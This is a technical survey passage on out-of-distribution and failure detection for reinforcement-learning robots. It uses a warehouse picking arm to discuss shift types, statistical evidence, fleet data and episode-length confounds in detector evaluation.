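Many researchers sort shifts by the part of the system that changes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a change *sensory* if it alters what the agent observes but not how the environment works, and *semantic* if it alters the transition distribution. In the formula for the probability of an episode, a sensory shift changes the sensor model $E$ and a semantic shift changes $T$. A smear on the picking arm's lens is sensory, and a worn suction cup is semantic if the operator does not measure its condition.

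The terms come from image classification, where a sensory shift changes the appearance of the images and a semantic shift changes which classes they belong to. Reinforcement learning has no such classes, so the comparison is loose. Haider and colleagues (2023) reserve "out-of-distribution" for semantic shifts, arguing that methods for detecting sensor noise already exist and apply to most reinforcement-learning systems. Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no good name for detecting changes in the observations, which a lot of earlier work had studied. They also point out that both kinds of shift can occur together, as in a hailstorm, when ice disturbs a self-driving car's camera images and makes the road slippery. They therefore propose "generalized out-of-distribution detection" for detecting either kind.

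*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) had already made the same distinction with the plainer terms "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected", but the newer terms are still used, for example in *DEEDEE* (2025). In robotics, "semantic" can also refer to the meaning of a scene that could make a robot unreliable, as in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023). A box with a life-size photograph of a bottle on it might be semantically odd in this sense, even though it slides and sticks like any other box.

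The sensory and semantic categories do not cover everything that can change. A new mix of items alters the start states, and a software update alters the policy, but neither change is sensory or semantic by the definitions above. Researchers sometimes apply the terms loosely. In 2023, Haider and colleagues said that a semantic change should alter the transitions, but in 2024 they called all five changes in their experiment semantic, including the box that started near the edge of the table.

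The categories are also hard to tell apart in the data, because a sensory shift can change more than the observations. If a smear makes the arm misjudge where a bottle stands, more grasps slip and episodes get longer, as they do with a worn suction cup. The observed transitions change too, since the smear affects the images before and after each action. This may explain why the detector that Haider and colleagues built for semantic shifts in 2023 tied for first place on an older benchmark of sensor noise, as Nasvytis and colleagues report. *DEEDEE* likewise finds that many kinds of anomaly affect trajectories in related ways.

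To find the cause of an alarm, the operator can test the parts separately. She can check the camera by photographing a calibration card under fixed lighting, then check the mechanics by running a fixed series of motions with a standard item. Because the item and motions are the same every time, a difference can't come from the start states or the policy.

### Whether harmless shifts matter

Most changes in a warehouse make no difference to the arm, and Farid and colleagues argue that a detector should ignore them. If a drone flies equally well in any light, a change in lighting shouldn't raise an alarm. They tested this with a simulated drone whose cost depended on how close it came to obstacles. In one setting, with four randomly placed obstacles, the average cost was almost the same as in training (0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1). Two common detectors that rely on the outputs of the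 drone's neural network still raised alarms for 100 and 98.6 percent of the test batches, while the cost-based detectors did so for 0.1 percent.

Part of this gap comes from poor calibration, since the two common detectors also raised too many false alarms in new environments drawn from the training distribution. But a well-calibrated test of the images might also have raised an alarm, and that alarm would have been correct under the visitation definition because the obstacles were arranged differently.

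Costs can also reveal a change that the images don't show. Farid and colleagues used a fan to create wind of up to about 5 meters per second around a real drone. The drone's policy chose its maneuvers from depth images, which don't show wind, but the costs rose, and the detectors raised an alarm at the highest wind speed. This is a good argument against monitoring only the policy's inputs or outputs, but a weaker one against comparing whole trajectories, because wind also pushes the drone off its usual path.

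Luo and colleagues give the main argument for reacting before performance falls. A bolt can loosen slowly while the machine keeps working, so a monitor of the success rate would detect nothing until the bolt suddenly drops out. Well-designed machines also compensate for small errors, which can remain hidden until several add up. With a large fleet, there may be no one able to judge how well each run went.

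They demonstrated the benefit on a laboratory robot that used a camera to navigate to a docking target. After each run, they added a white strip to the target to imitate paint chipping off. Their monitor raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot failed at run 30, so an operator would have had nine runs to act. Their robot tests show that such a monitor can give early warning. But every shift in those tests, including two on a simulated runway, eventually led to failure, so they don't measure how many alarms the monitor would raise for changes that never cause failure.

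A finer measure of performance might have given early warning too. A docking run counted as a success if the robot came within 10 centimeters of its goal in each direction within 20 seconds. If its error had grown from 2 to 9 centimeters before the first failure, the success rate would have stayed at 100 percent, but a penalty proportional to the error would have more than quadrupled. A finer measure doesn't help with a bolt that holds perfectly until it falls out. The operator then has to measure something closer to the cause, such as the play in the joint.

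Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect a problem only after the robot has incurred costs in the new environment, and suggest predicting costs instead. Average cost can also miss a change in what goes wrong. Suppose the arm used to drop one item in 20, mostly boxes of socks, and still drops one in 20, but now mostly glass bottles. If every drop has a cost of 1, the average has not changed. The operator could fix this by making the cost proportional to the damage, but she would have to think of it beforehand. She also needs to know the cost of each episode. Haider and colleagues (2024) say rewards are usually unavailable after deployment, while Farid and colleagues consider them easy to measure in many robots, since a gripper can sense whether it holds something. For the picking arm, a scale under the tote would be enough.

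The case against reacting to every shift is that inspections take time. In their experiment with the simulated arm, Haider and colleagues also counted alarms that did not help prevent an accident. Their three detectors had false positive rates between 81 and 85 percent, averaged over the five changes. The conditions had changed, so many of these alarms were false only because there was no accident to prevent. Haider and colleagues conclude that detecting an unfamiliar situation does not show that it is dangerous.

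Whether these alarms are worthwhile therefore depends on how often harmless changes occur. Suppose that one bolt loosens per year, that missing it would stop the arm for 40 hours, and that each alarm leads to a one-hour inspection which would find the loose bolt. If a harmless change occurs once a month, the operator spends 13 hours a year on inspections, including the one for the bolt, to prevent 40 hours of downtime. If one occurs every week, she spends 53 hours, which is more than the downtime she prevents. She can reduce the number of harmless alarms by leaving out measurements that rarely matter, such as the color of the wall behind the bin, and keeping those that show wear, such as motor current and vibration. Once she knows that a change is harmless, she can record a new reference set that includes it.

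Published tests often leave out harmless shifts. Haider and colleagues (2023) expect an alarm only for severe changes, which they also expect to disturb the policy, so their definition includes harm indirectly. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered gravity, masses and images in simple simulated tasks, then tested detectors only on the versions where the trained policy failed. Danesh and Fern excluded changes that made the policy fail completely soon after they began, because such failures are easy to detect and the purpose is to warn before a disaster. Their choice suits an operator worried about loose bolts. Neither their benchmark nor Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's was designed to measure how many alarms harmless changes would cause.

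The two sides are mostly concerned with different decisions. An operator deciding whether to stop the arm needs evidence that it is doing its job badly, and a change in the images is not enough. A change in the motor current may justify sending a technician, even while every item still reaches the tote. The operator can run both kinds of monitor, as long as she counts the false alarms from both.

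| The operator's question | What she should compare | A change she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the recordings changed? | Episode distribution | A worn joint at angles the policy never uses |
| Do normal events happen at the wrong time? | Distribution at each time step | A flickering lamp that is on equally often at every time step |
| Does the policy now work with unfamiliar images? | Visitation distribution | The same images in a different order |
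| Do the same actions have different results? | Transition distribution | A switch from boxes to bottles |
| Has the camera changed? | Images of a calibration card | A worn suction cup |
| Is the arm doing its job worse? | Reward or task cost | A bolt that is loose but still holds |

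## One odd observation, one odd episode, or a changed population of episodes

An alarm can mean that one observation is rare, that one episode has gone wrong from some time step on, or that episodes now come from a different distribution. These claims need different amounts of evidence and justify different reactions. If a label peels off a box and covers the picking arm's camera lens, a single image is enough to show that the camera is blocked, but not that labels come off more often than before.

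*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes an alarm that a single observation can trigger. As a robot reaches for a door handle, a detector compares each image from its wrist camera with the most similar reference image, and flags the new image as anomalous if the two differ by more than a threshold. If a person is blocking the handle, the robot can change its motion to avoid a collision. Such an alarm is useful even if no distribution has changed, since a policy can be unreliable on any input that was rare in its training data. But *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026) reports that outlier detectors for industrial robots often mistake uncommon but normal tasks for mechanical trouble.

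An episode can go wrong even when no single image is odd. If the arm keeps returning to an item it cannot lift, every image looks like an ordinary second attempt. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) therefore monitors how much the distribution of the policy's actions changes over the course of an episode, which reveals erratic behavior. It also uses a vision-language model (a neural network that interprets images and text) to judge progress on the task from the camera. The researchers caution that there may be other kinds of failure. Agia (2026) includes the same monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* and stresses that it needs no recordings of past failures.

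| Claim | Evidence it needs | Reaction it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| This observation is rare | One observation, compared with reference observations | Take another image, slow down or stop |
| This episode has gone wrong | Time steps that are unusual together, compared with whole reference episodes | Abandon the attempt, start again or call a person |
| Episodes now come from another distribution | Usually several independent episodes | Inspect the machine, collect new data or retrain the policy |

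The reactions also differ in urgency. In an example by Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone flying at high speed may be unable to avoid a collision if it misses an obstacle in a single image, although missing a distant bird probably does no harm. Over a whole flight, the drone may tolerate sporadic errors, but not the consistent errors it makes at night because it was trained on daytime data. Someone therefore has to work out how many missed detections in a row would cause a crash. Retraining can wait until after the flight.

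Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise want monitors to detect both single odd inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. For example, the lights in a warehouse can fail suddenly, while the plants around an agricultural robot change slowly. After a lasting change, engineers might have to retrain both the detector and the robot's model, and revise the *safety case*, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe.

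### Telling a shift from a rare event

Luo and colleagues argue that without several samples it is "arguably impossible" to claim that a distribution has shifted, because one strange sample could be a rare event. For example, the current in the arm's elbow motor might spike in 1 percent of reference episodes, when an item gets wedged under the rim of the bin. A failing gearbox would also cause spikes, so the operator can't tell from one spike whether the gearbox is failing.

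One spike is weak evidence. Even with a healthy gearbox, the probability of at least one spike in 50 independent episodes is about 40 percent, and the probability of two or more is 9 percent. But for the number $X$ of episodes with a spike,

$$P(X\geq 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{50}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{50-k}\approx 0.0016.$$

Four episodes with spikes would therefore be very surprising if nothing had changed.

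This calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal rate exactly. If her 1 percent comes from two spikes in 200 reference episodes, the true rate could easily be 2 or 3 percent. She can allow for this with the shuffling test. Six of the 250 episodes now have spikes, and if the episodes are in random order, the probability that at least four of those six are among the newest 50 is 0.016. This is still fairly strong evidence, but the p-value is ten times as high as when the normal rate was assumed to be known.

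She also has to choose the event before looking at the new data. If she watches for 20 kinds of event, each with a 1 percent chance per episode, the probability that at least one kind occurs in four or more of 50 episodes can be as high as 3.2 percent (20 × 0.0016). The same correction applies if she decides to count the spikes only after noticing them, but it is harder to make because she has to estimate how many other oddities would have caught her attention.

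A p-value of 0.0016 does not mean that the gearbox is failing with a probability of 99.84 percent. That probability also depends on how common such failures are and how often they cause spikes. Suppose the operator thinks beforehand that there is a 1 percent chance of a failing gearbox, which would cause spikes in 10 percent of episodes instead of 1. A single episode with a spike multiplies the odds of a failing gearbox by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 9 percent. Spikes in exactly four of 50 episodes multiply the original odds by

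$$\left(\frac{0.10}{0.01}\right)^4\left(\frac{0.90}{0.99}\right)^{46}\approx 125,$$

which raises the probability to 56 percent. That is a good reason to open the gearbox, but not to order a new one without looking.

When each alarm leads to retraining, mistaking a rare event for a shift wastes a round of training and can make the policy drift. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) uses a detector to decide when a robot's policy should adapt to new conditions, so missing a real change delays a useful update. The detector flagged at least 96 percent of anomalous episodes for each of five simulated robots, with a threshold set to target one false alarm per 100 normal stretches of data.

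### Forty odd images from one episode

Luo and colleagues explain that several unusual samples from one episode might be no better evidence of a shift than a single sample. Suppose a label covers the lens in 1 percent of reference episodes and stays there for four seconds, while the camera takes forty images. If the operator treated these as forty independent events with a 1 percent chance each, she would calculate a probability of $10^{-80}$. But the true probability is 1 percent, because the label stays in place for all forty images.

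The number of odd images can matter if it is unusual. For example, an obstruction that lasts four seconds is unusual if labels normally fall off within one. The operator can account for this by recording the longest obstruction in each episode and ranking the new value against the 200 reference values. The forty images then count as one measurement of duration.

Because images within an episode are correlated, comparing one episode with a shuffled pool of images from many can also be misleading. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a self-driving car learns from images of many trips in all kinds of weather, but probably encounters only one kind on any given trip. Suppose it rains on one trip in ten, both during training and afterward. Every image from a rainy trip shows rain, compared with about a tenth of the images in the pool. A test that treated the images as independent would report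 a shift on every rainy trip, even though rainy trips are no more common than before.

### When one episode is enough

There are two good reasons not to wait for more episodes. The first is that some observations are almost impossible under the reference conditions. The arm's camera is mounted on a bracket and points at the bin, so if an image shows the ceiling, the operator doesn't need to wait for three more like it. Suppose a secure bracket would produce such an image in one episode in a million, and a loose one in one episode in ten. One image then multiplies the odds of a loose bracket by 100,000. If the operator had put the probability of a loose bracket at 1 percent, it is now about 99.9 percent.

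The figure of one in a million comes from the operator's knowledge of how the camera is mounted. It can't come from the reference set, because with 200 episodes the p-value from ranking is never below 1/201, however strange the new episode is. Even if a detector gives the image an enormous score, the operator can conclude only that it is stranger than anything in the reference set, unless someone has shown how scores relate to probabilities.

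Even an impossible image doesn't prove that later episodes will be different. A technician may have taken the camera off to clean it and put it back a minute later. But if the operator knows that the cause will outlast the reset, she can conclude that the distribution has changed for the time being. A loose bracket, for example, stays loose because the reset doesn't tighten it. Luo and colleagues are therefore right about a monitor that has only the recordings, but an operator who knows the machine can sometimes detect the change from one episode.

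The other objection is that some failures must be detected quickly. Greenberg and Mannor say that changes should often be detected within tens of episodes, but critical failures in less than one. The monitor that Luo and colleagues built for decisions between runs cannot detect failures that fast. After each run, a neural network predicts which of two images, one old and one new, is more recent. Each correct prediction multiplies the monitor's running score by 1.46, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 runs.

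An operator doesn't need proof of a shift to react to a possible danger. After one current spike, the probability of a failing gearbox is only 9 percent. That is too low to justify replacing the gearbox, but pausing the arm for a few seconds disrupts so little that it can be worthwhile even if nine out of ten pauses are unnecessary.

Between these extremes, the number of episodes depends on the size of the change. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* gives a formula for this. Training yields an upper limit on the policy's average cost that holds with high confidence. If the average cost in $n$ new episodes exceeds this limit by $\tau$, then the p-value for "no worse than in training" is at most

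$$p\leq e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

With costs between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.05, an excess of 0.5 takes 6 episodes to detect and an excess of 0.1 takes 150. When the paper's researchers gave bowls to a robot arm that had learned to grasp mugs, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with the real arm.

The detector can also return "unknown" when the cost is too close to the cost in training to support either conclusion. An operator with few episodes should expect this result often, and she can respond by keeping the arm running under closer supervision while she collects more episodes. A monitor that reports only "shift" or "no shift" would not show her that the evidence is inconclusive.

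### Changes that begin during an episode

Some changes start in the middle of an episode. Suppose the arm's vacuum hose splits at time step 240 of a 300-step episode, and the suction reading is 10 units lower from then on. The average over the episode falls by only 2 units, because four fifths of the readings are normal. The operator would be more likely to notice the split if she looked for the moment when the readings changed.

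Readings change in normal episodes too. For example, suction rises when the cup seals against an item and falls when the arm lets go. According to *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, standard methods for finding change points assume a stable signal, so they raise false alarms whenever a robot goes from one movement to the next. A detector can avoid these false alarms by comparing readings with those from the same stage of reference episodes. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) test detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing by comparing the scores after a fault begins with scores from undisturbed runs at the same time steps. They note that a method that adds up deviations over time suits lasting faults but may miss a brief one.

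The next episode helps to show whether the distribution has changed. A reset can clear a jammed box so that the arm works normally again. It doesn't repair a split hose, so the next episode is abnormal from its first grasp. The episode in which the hose split has 240 normal time steps and 60 abnormal ones. The operator should keep it for diagnosis but leave it out of any new reference set, because it represents neither condition.

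### Changes that affect only some episodes

A change may also leave most episodes as they were. If it affects a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the new episode distribution is

$$P_{\text{new}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon\,Q,$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the affected episodes. Suppose one item in ten is a bag of rice, and the arm normally drops 5 percent of all items, bags included. Then the supplier switches to a slippery plastic and the arm drops 55 percent of the bags. Its overall drop rate only doubles, from 5 to 10 percent.

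If the operator raises an alarm at six or more drops in 50 episodes, her false alarm rate is 3.8 percent and she has a 38 percent chance of detecting the new bags. Looking only at the five episodes with bags removes the noise from the other 45. If she then raises an alarm at two or more drops, her false alarm rate falls to 2.3 percent and her chance of detection rises to 87 percent.

This works only if she thinks to separate the bags. If she tests ten types of item separately, she has ten chances of a false alarm and needs a stricter threshold for each. When she doesn't know which episodes a change might affect, she can count extreme episodes instead of comparing averages, as with the current spikes. A fault that affects one episode in ten may barely change the average current but still make spikes several times as common.

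### Slow drift

With slow drift, consecutive episodes are almost the same, and the change becomes visible only over many episodes. Suppose the arm's motor current rises by 0.01 units per episode as a joint wears, while random variation between episodes has a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the operator compares each batch of 20 episodes with the previous batch, the expected difference is always 0.2 units, less than its standard error of 0.32. If she instead compares each batch with her 200 reference episodes, the expected difference after 100 new episodes is about 0.9 units, almost four times its standard error of 0.23.

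A fixed reference set has the opposite problem of causing false alarms when conditions change harmlessly. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) acknowledges that its detector may raise them when a robot moves to a new but normal situation, such as different terrain. It suggests either updating the reference data periodically or keeping separate reference distributions for the robot and its surroundings. With separate references, the arm's operator could update the lighting reference every season and keep the motor reference fixed.

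Detection delay is also less informative for drift, because the first tiny change may be harmless and impossible to detect. The time between the alarm and a failure is a more useful measure, but the operator also has to know how long the repair takes. A warning nine episodes ahead, as in Luo and colleagues' docking trial, is enough if she can stop after the next episode, but the picking arm completes nine episodes in about three minutes, which may be too short for a repair.

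### Fleets

A fleet can supply several episodes at once. Luo and colleagues count each robot's run as a separate episode. At one flight a day each, one aircraft would take 13 days to supply the 13 runs their monitor needs, while 13 aircraft would take one day. They say a large enough fleet could even make the monitor useful for sudden changes, as long as these don't cause immediate failure.

The wait gets shorter only if the change affects many robots. New packaging affects every arm that handles it, but a failing gearbox affects only one. If that arm's drop rate rises from 5 to 55 percent in a fleet of 50, the fleet's average rises only from 5 to 6 percent. The operator should therefore pool the data but also compare each arm with its own past. Comparing the arm with the others still helps to find the cause, since a fault in one arm's gearbox won't make the other arms drop more items.

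Robots at the same site may all react to the same event. Suppose 50 arms work in ten separate halls, five to a hall. In each hall, sunlight through a skylight dazzles all five cameras at once in 1 percent of episodes. The operator looks at one episode from each arm and finds that four or more cameras were dazzled. If the arms were independent, the probability would again be 0.0016. But glare in one hall dazzles five cameras, and the probability of glare in at least one of the ten halls is 0.096, about 60 times as high. The operator should count halls instead. The probability of glare in two or more halls is 0.004, provided the sun reaches each hall independently. If a clear sky makes glare likely in all ten, the halls are not independent either, and she has to compare different days.

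Whether arms at the same site provide independent evidence depends on the suspected cause. Sunlight doesn't wear out gearboxes, so two gearbox failures in the same hall may well be independent evidence of a design fault. They are weaker evidence if both gearboxes came from the same faulty batch. To test a software update, the operator can install it on half the arms in each hall and compare them with the rest.

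## Comparing episodes of different length

The picking arm's operator has to compare episodes of 100 time steps with episodes of 300, whether she is judging one episode or a whole fleet's data. Since an episode can end in success, failure or a time-out, its length is evidence of how the task went. But length also affects sums, averages and maxima taken over an episode, even when no single observation is unusual.

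The time limit is partly a matter of choice. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. People who watched videos of the failed episodes found that some looked fine until the end and failed only because time ran out. With a longer limit, some of these might have succeeded. Changing the limit changes the episode lengths and the failure rate even when the robot works exactly as before, so the operator should record the limit with her reference set.

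### Long episodes dominate pooled data

Half of the 200 reference episodes are long, but they supply 30,000 of the 40,000 images, or 75 percent. If a share $p$ of the episodes is long, their share of the pooled time steps is

$$w=\frac{300\,p}{300\,p+100\,(1-p)}.$$

If long episodes become 60 percent of all episodes, they supply 82 percent of the images. A difference between two sets of pooled images can therefore come from a change either in what each kind of episode looks like or in how common each kind is.

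When the mix of short and long episodes changes, an average pooled over all time steps can hide a real shift. Suppose a robot arm's motor draws an average of 5 amperes in short episodes and 6 in long ones, and long episodes supply three quarters of the time steps, so the pooled average is 5.75. Then a bearing wears, and the current rises by 0.1 amperes in every episode. In the same week, easier items reduce the share of long episodes to 40 percent, so they supply only two thirds of the time steps. The pooled average rises to about 5.767, only a sixth of the true increase. An operator who compares short and long episodes separately would see the full increase in each group.

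How much weight a long episode should get depends on the question. Every time step should count equally if she wants to know which images the policy has to deal with, and every episode should count equally if she wants to know how episodes go. When long and short episodes have the same expected value, weighting episodes equally also gives a more precise average. With the correlation of 0.1 from the brightness example, the pooled average of the reference images is as precise as an average of about 1,540 independent images, compared with about 1,890 for the average of the 200 episode means. She can use either average in the shuffling test, as long as she shuffles whole episodes.

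### What sums and averages hide

Suppose a detector gives each image a strangeness score that averages 1 under normal conditions. The scores then total about 100 in a short episode of 100 images and about 300 in a long episode of 300 images. If a smeared lens doubles every score in a short episode, its total rises to about 200, still far below the 300 of a normal long episode.

Summed rewards can mislead in the same way. If the arm's only reward were a deduction of 0.001 per time step, dropping an item after 50 time steps would earn −0.05, while a quick success after 100 would earn −0.1. The extra point for a success prevents this, but the sum is still higher for an item dropped after 50 time steps than for one dropped after 250. Greenberg and Mannor's reward test avoids the problem by assuming a fixed episode length, although it can include an episode that is still running.

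Averaging readings over an episode removes the effect of its length, even when the length is evidence of a fault. If a weak motor makes every motion take twice as long but the readings are otherwise the same, the average doesn't change. Averaging also dilutes brief events, especially in long episodes. A fault that adds 10 units for two seconds raises the average of a 10-second episode by 2 units, but that of a 30-second episode by only 0.67. In a healthy reference set, the most extreme averages tend to come from short episodes, because their averages are noisier, while the most extreme single readings tend to come from long episodes, because they have more readings.

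### When a clock passes for a failure detector

A detector can seem to recognize failures when it only recognizes long episodes. Suppose every successful episode has 100 time steps and every failed episode has 300. A program assigns a random number to each time step, without using the images, and scores each episode by its largest number. When a successful episode is compared with a failed one, each of their 400 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the failed episode scores higher with probability 300/400. The program therefore has an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting failures.

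This problem occurs in the LIBERO benchmark, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that *SAFE* uses. The simulator stops an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed episodes always run to the time limit, so a score that only counted time steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC. In its other tests, all episodes of a task have the same length, whether or not the robot succeeds.

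*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured how well four detectors appear to work without such a correction. Over 500 whole episodes, the AUROC was 0.836 for a detector that compares the policy's outputs under different instructions, 0.959 for one that alters the images, and 1.000 for both the one that adds noise inside the network and the one that checks whether successive plans agree. The researchers reject all four figures because length alone is enough to tell which episodes failed. They suspect that other benchmarks that stop episodes early may have the same flaw, but they did not check published detectors for it.

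Cutting every episode to a short prefix solves the problem, but it also prevents testing how well a detector finds late failures. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* also uses a comparison that keeps late failures by comparing, at each time step, only the episodes that are still running. On the picking arm, that would mean comparing a new episode at time step 150 with the 100 long reference episodes at that step. In the paper's comparison, only the detector that compares instructions was informative from the first time the policy planned its actions.

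Episode length is still useful to an operator. If an episode on the arm is still running after 100 time steps, the first grasp has probably slipped. The operator can learn this from a clock, so a more complicated detector is worth installing only if it does better than a clock. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* includes episode length as a baseline for this reason.

An AUROC can also give long episodes too much weight. If researchers pool all time steps and measure how well the score separates bad steps from good ones, a long episode counts more than a short one. Using one score per episode gives every episode equal weight. *FailureSpot* (2026), another failure detector for vision-language-action models, reports AUROCs for both time steps and whole episodes.

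### One observation per episode

The simplest way to give all episodes equal weight is to draw one random observation from each, as Luo and colleagues did. Long episodes would then supply half of the arm's reference images instead of 75 percent. This assumes that episodes are exchangeable, but not that they have the same length.

The main weakness of drawing images at random is that it often misses brief events. A label that covers the lens for two seconds appears in 20 images, and a random draw finds one of them with probability 1/5 in a short episode and 1/15 in a long one. Random drawing also misses changes in the order of events, such as a flickering lamp.

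### Two numbers instead of hundreds

A summary can use all the observations and still give one set of numbers per episode. The abstract of *DEEDEE* describes such a method, with the episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. The algorithm in the paper is different. It slides a window of ten time steps along the episode and computes two numbers per sensor: the average of the ten readings, and the similarity of the last reading to the other nine. For readings $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$, the similarity is

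$$k=s\,\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\Bigr).$$

The researchers set $s$ to 1.5 and used 100 validation episodes to choose $\sigma$. If all ten readings are 5, the similarity $k$ is 1.5. If the last reading rises to 6 and $\sigma^2$ is 9, $k$ falls to 0.55, while the average only rises from 5 to 5.1. The similarity is better for detecting a sudden change, while the average is better for detecting a lasting change in level.

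For each sensor, an *isolation forest* then scores the pair of numbers by how few random cuts separate it from the other pairs. An unusual pair lies apart from the rest, so a few cuts are enough to separate it. The detector averages these scores over all sensors.

The researchers trained *DEEDEE* on 45 episodes of simulated control tasks and tested it on 100, in which an anomaly began partway through and lasted to the end. They compared it with DEXTER, a detector by Nasvytis and colleagues that computes 794 numbers per sensor from windows of the same size. In twelve tests with noise in the observations, the average AUROC was 0.86 for *DEEDEE* and 0.81 for DEXTER. In twelve tests where the noise affected the simulated physics, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70. In 20 tests designed by Haider and colleagues, *DEEDEE* did slightly worse than DEXTER, with 0.76 against 0.79. Training took about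 two seconds for *DEEDEE* and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

These results are good for such a simple method, but the paper overstates them. It says *DEEDEE* beat the 2023 detector by Haider and colleagues in all twelve tests with noisy observations, but in one of them the results table shows 0.87 for the older detector and 0.82 for *DEEDEE*. The older detector led by much more in four of the five tests with severe changes to Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target. It scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in those four, and *DEEDEE* scored between 0.65 and 0.72. The older detector predicts each state from the previous state and action. *DEEDEE* doesn't use the actions, so it can miss a change in what the actions do if the readings still look ordinary.

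It can also miss changes in order, because rearranging the first nine readings of a window changes neither number. Because it treats each sensor separately, it can miss a change in how two sensors relate, for example if the motor current starts to rise when the arm slows down instead of when it speeds up. The test episodes had a set length, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on episodes of different lengths.

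### Cutting, padding and stretching

An operator can also cut every episode to the same length, such as 100 time steps. This makes the episodes comparable, but she loses every second grasp and half of her images. A new episode that ends after 60 time steps because the arm dropped the item is too short to include. It is also the kind of failure she is looking for, so she has to count such episodes separately.

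Padding extends the short episodes instead. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which looks for signs of failure in vision-language-action models, repeats the last score of each successful episode until all have the same length. This assumes that the score would have stayed the same if the episode had continued. But suppose the score is a running total that grows by 0.1 per time step. An episode of 100 steps then ends at 10, and one of 300 steps ends at 30. After padding, their average at step 300 is 20, although any episode that lasts that long has a score of 30. One of the two versions of *SAFE* uses a running total, adding a number between 0 and 1 at every time step.

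Resampling stretches or compresses all episodes to the same number of points, for example by keeping every third reading of the long ones. The resampled episodes line up only if they reach the same stage after the same share of their length, and the picking arm's episodes don't. The arm is carrying the item to the tote halfway through a short episode but going back to the bin halfway through a long one. Resampling also hides any change in speed, and a disturbance that lasts only one or two time steps can fall between the readings that remain.

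### Windows and the false alarms they add up to

Sliding-window methods compare stretches of equal length, so the episodes themselves can differ in length. These methods work if the change is visible within one window, but they can miss extra repetitions. If a robot arm tries five times to pick up an item instead of the usual two, every one-second window can look like part of a normal attempt.

Longer episodes also have more windows, and each is another chance of a false alarm. If the chance is 0.1 percent per window and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

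$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.999^{300}\approx 26\%$$

for episodes of 100 and 300 windows. With equal numbers of each, 18 percent of episodes have a false alarm. If a worn suction cup raises the share of long episodes to 70 percent, this rises to 21 percent, even if every window is as normal as before. Overlapping windows share readings, so their false alarms tend to come in clusters. This usually lowers the rate per episode, but the long episodes still have more.

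The remedy is to take the highest score in each episode and rank it against the highest scores in the reference episodes. Each episode then has one chance of a false alarm, however many windows it has. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does this with 19 successful runs per task, the fewest that can limit the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, and raises an alarm when a new run scores above all of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its threshold so that about 10 percent of its calibration runs would exceed it, which allows more false alarms.

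If an operator sets one threshold so that 5 percent of all healthy episodes cause an alarm, the false alarm rate can still differ between short and long episodes. With independent windows, the rate is about 2.5 percent for short episodes and 7.4 percent for long ones, and three quarters of the false alarms come from the long ones. If she judges episodes only after they end, she can rank each one against others of similar length. She can't do this while an episode is running because she doesn't yet know whether it will be short or long.

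Averaging scores over a longer window reduces false alarms but slows detection. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that its smoothed measure of whether successive plans agree sometimes reacted late, because the disagreement had to persist before the score crossed the threshold. The delay matters most in short episodes. On the picking arm, a window of 50 time steps gives its first score halfway through a short episode.

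### Matching episodes by progress

Another approach is to compare the same stages of two episodes, even if they occur at different times. *Dynamic time warping* does this by letting either sequence wait while the other moves on. For sequences $x$ and $y$, let $D(i,j)$ be the smallest total difference between the first $i$ readings of $x$ and the first $j$ of $y$. Then

$$D(i,j)=|x_i-y_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

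Time warping distinguishes a second grasp attempt from a slow first one. Suppose the suction readings in a reference episode are 0, 5, 5, 0, and a slower arm gives 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0. The time-warping distance between the two sequences is zero, because stretching the first produces the second. The distance between one grasp (0, 5, 0) and two grasps (0, 5, 0, 5, 0) is 5, because stretching can lengthen a grasp but not add one.

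Dynamic time warping ignores differences in timing, so it can't reveal a delay. If an arm freezes for ten seconds and its readings stay constant, its distance from the reference doesn't increase. The operator can limit how far the sequences may stretch, or test the amount of stretching as a separate score. The operator also needs to divide the total difference by the number of matched pairs, or long episodes will seem more unusual just because they have more pairs.

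A *hidden Markov model* describes an episode as a series of unobserved stages, such as reaching, gripping, carrying and releasing. Each stage has its own distribution of readings and a fixed probability of lasting another time step. Once the model has learned these from reference episodes, a monitor can estimate the arm's current stage and compare its readings with reference readings from the same stage, whether that stage starts after 40 time steps or 240. The estimate can be badly wrong if the arm does something that fits none of the stages.

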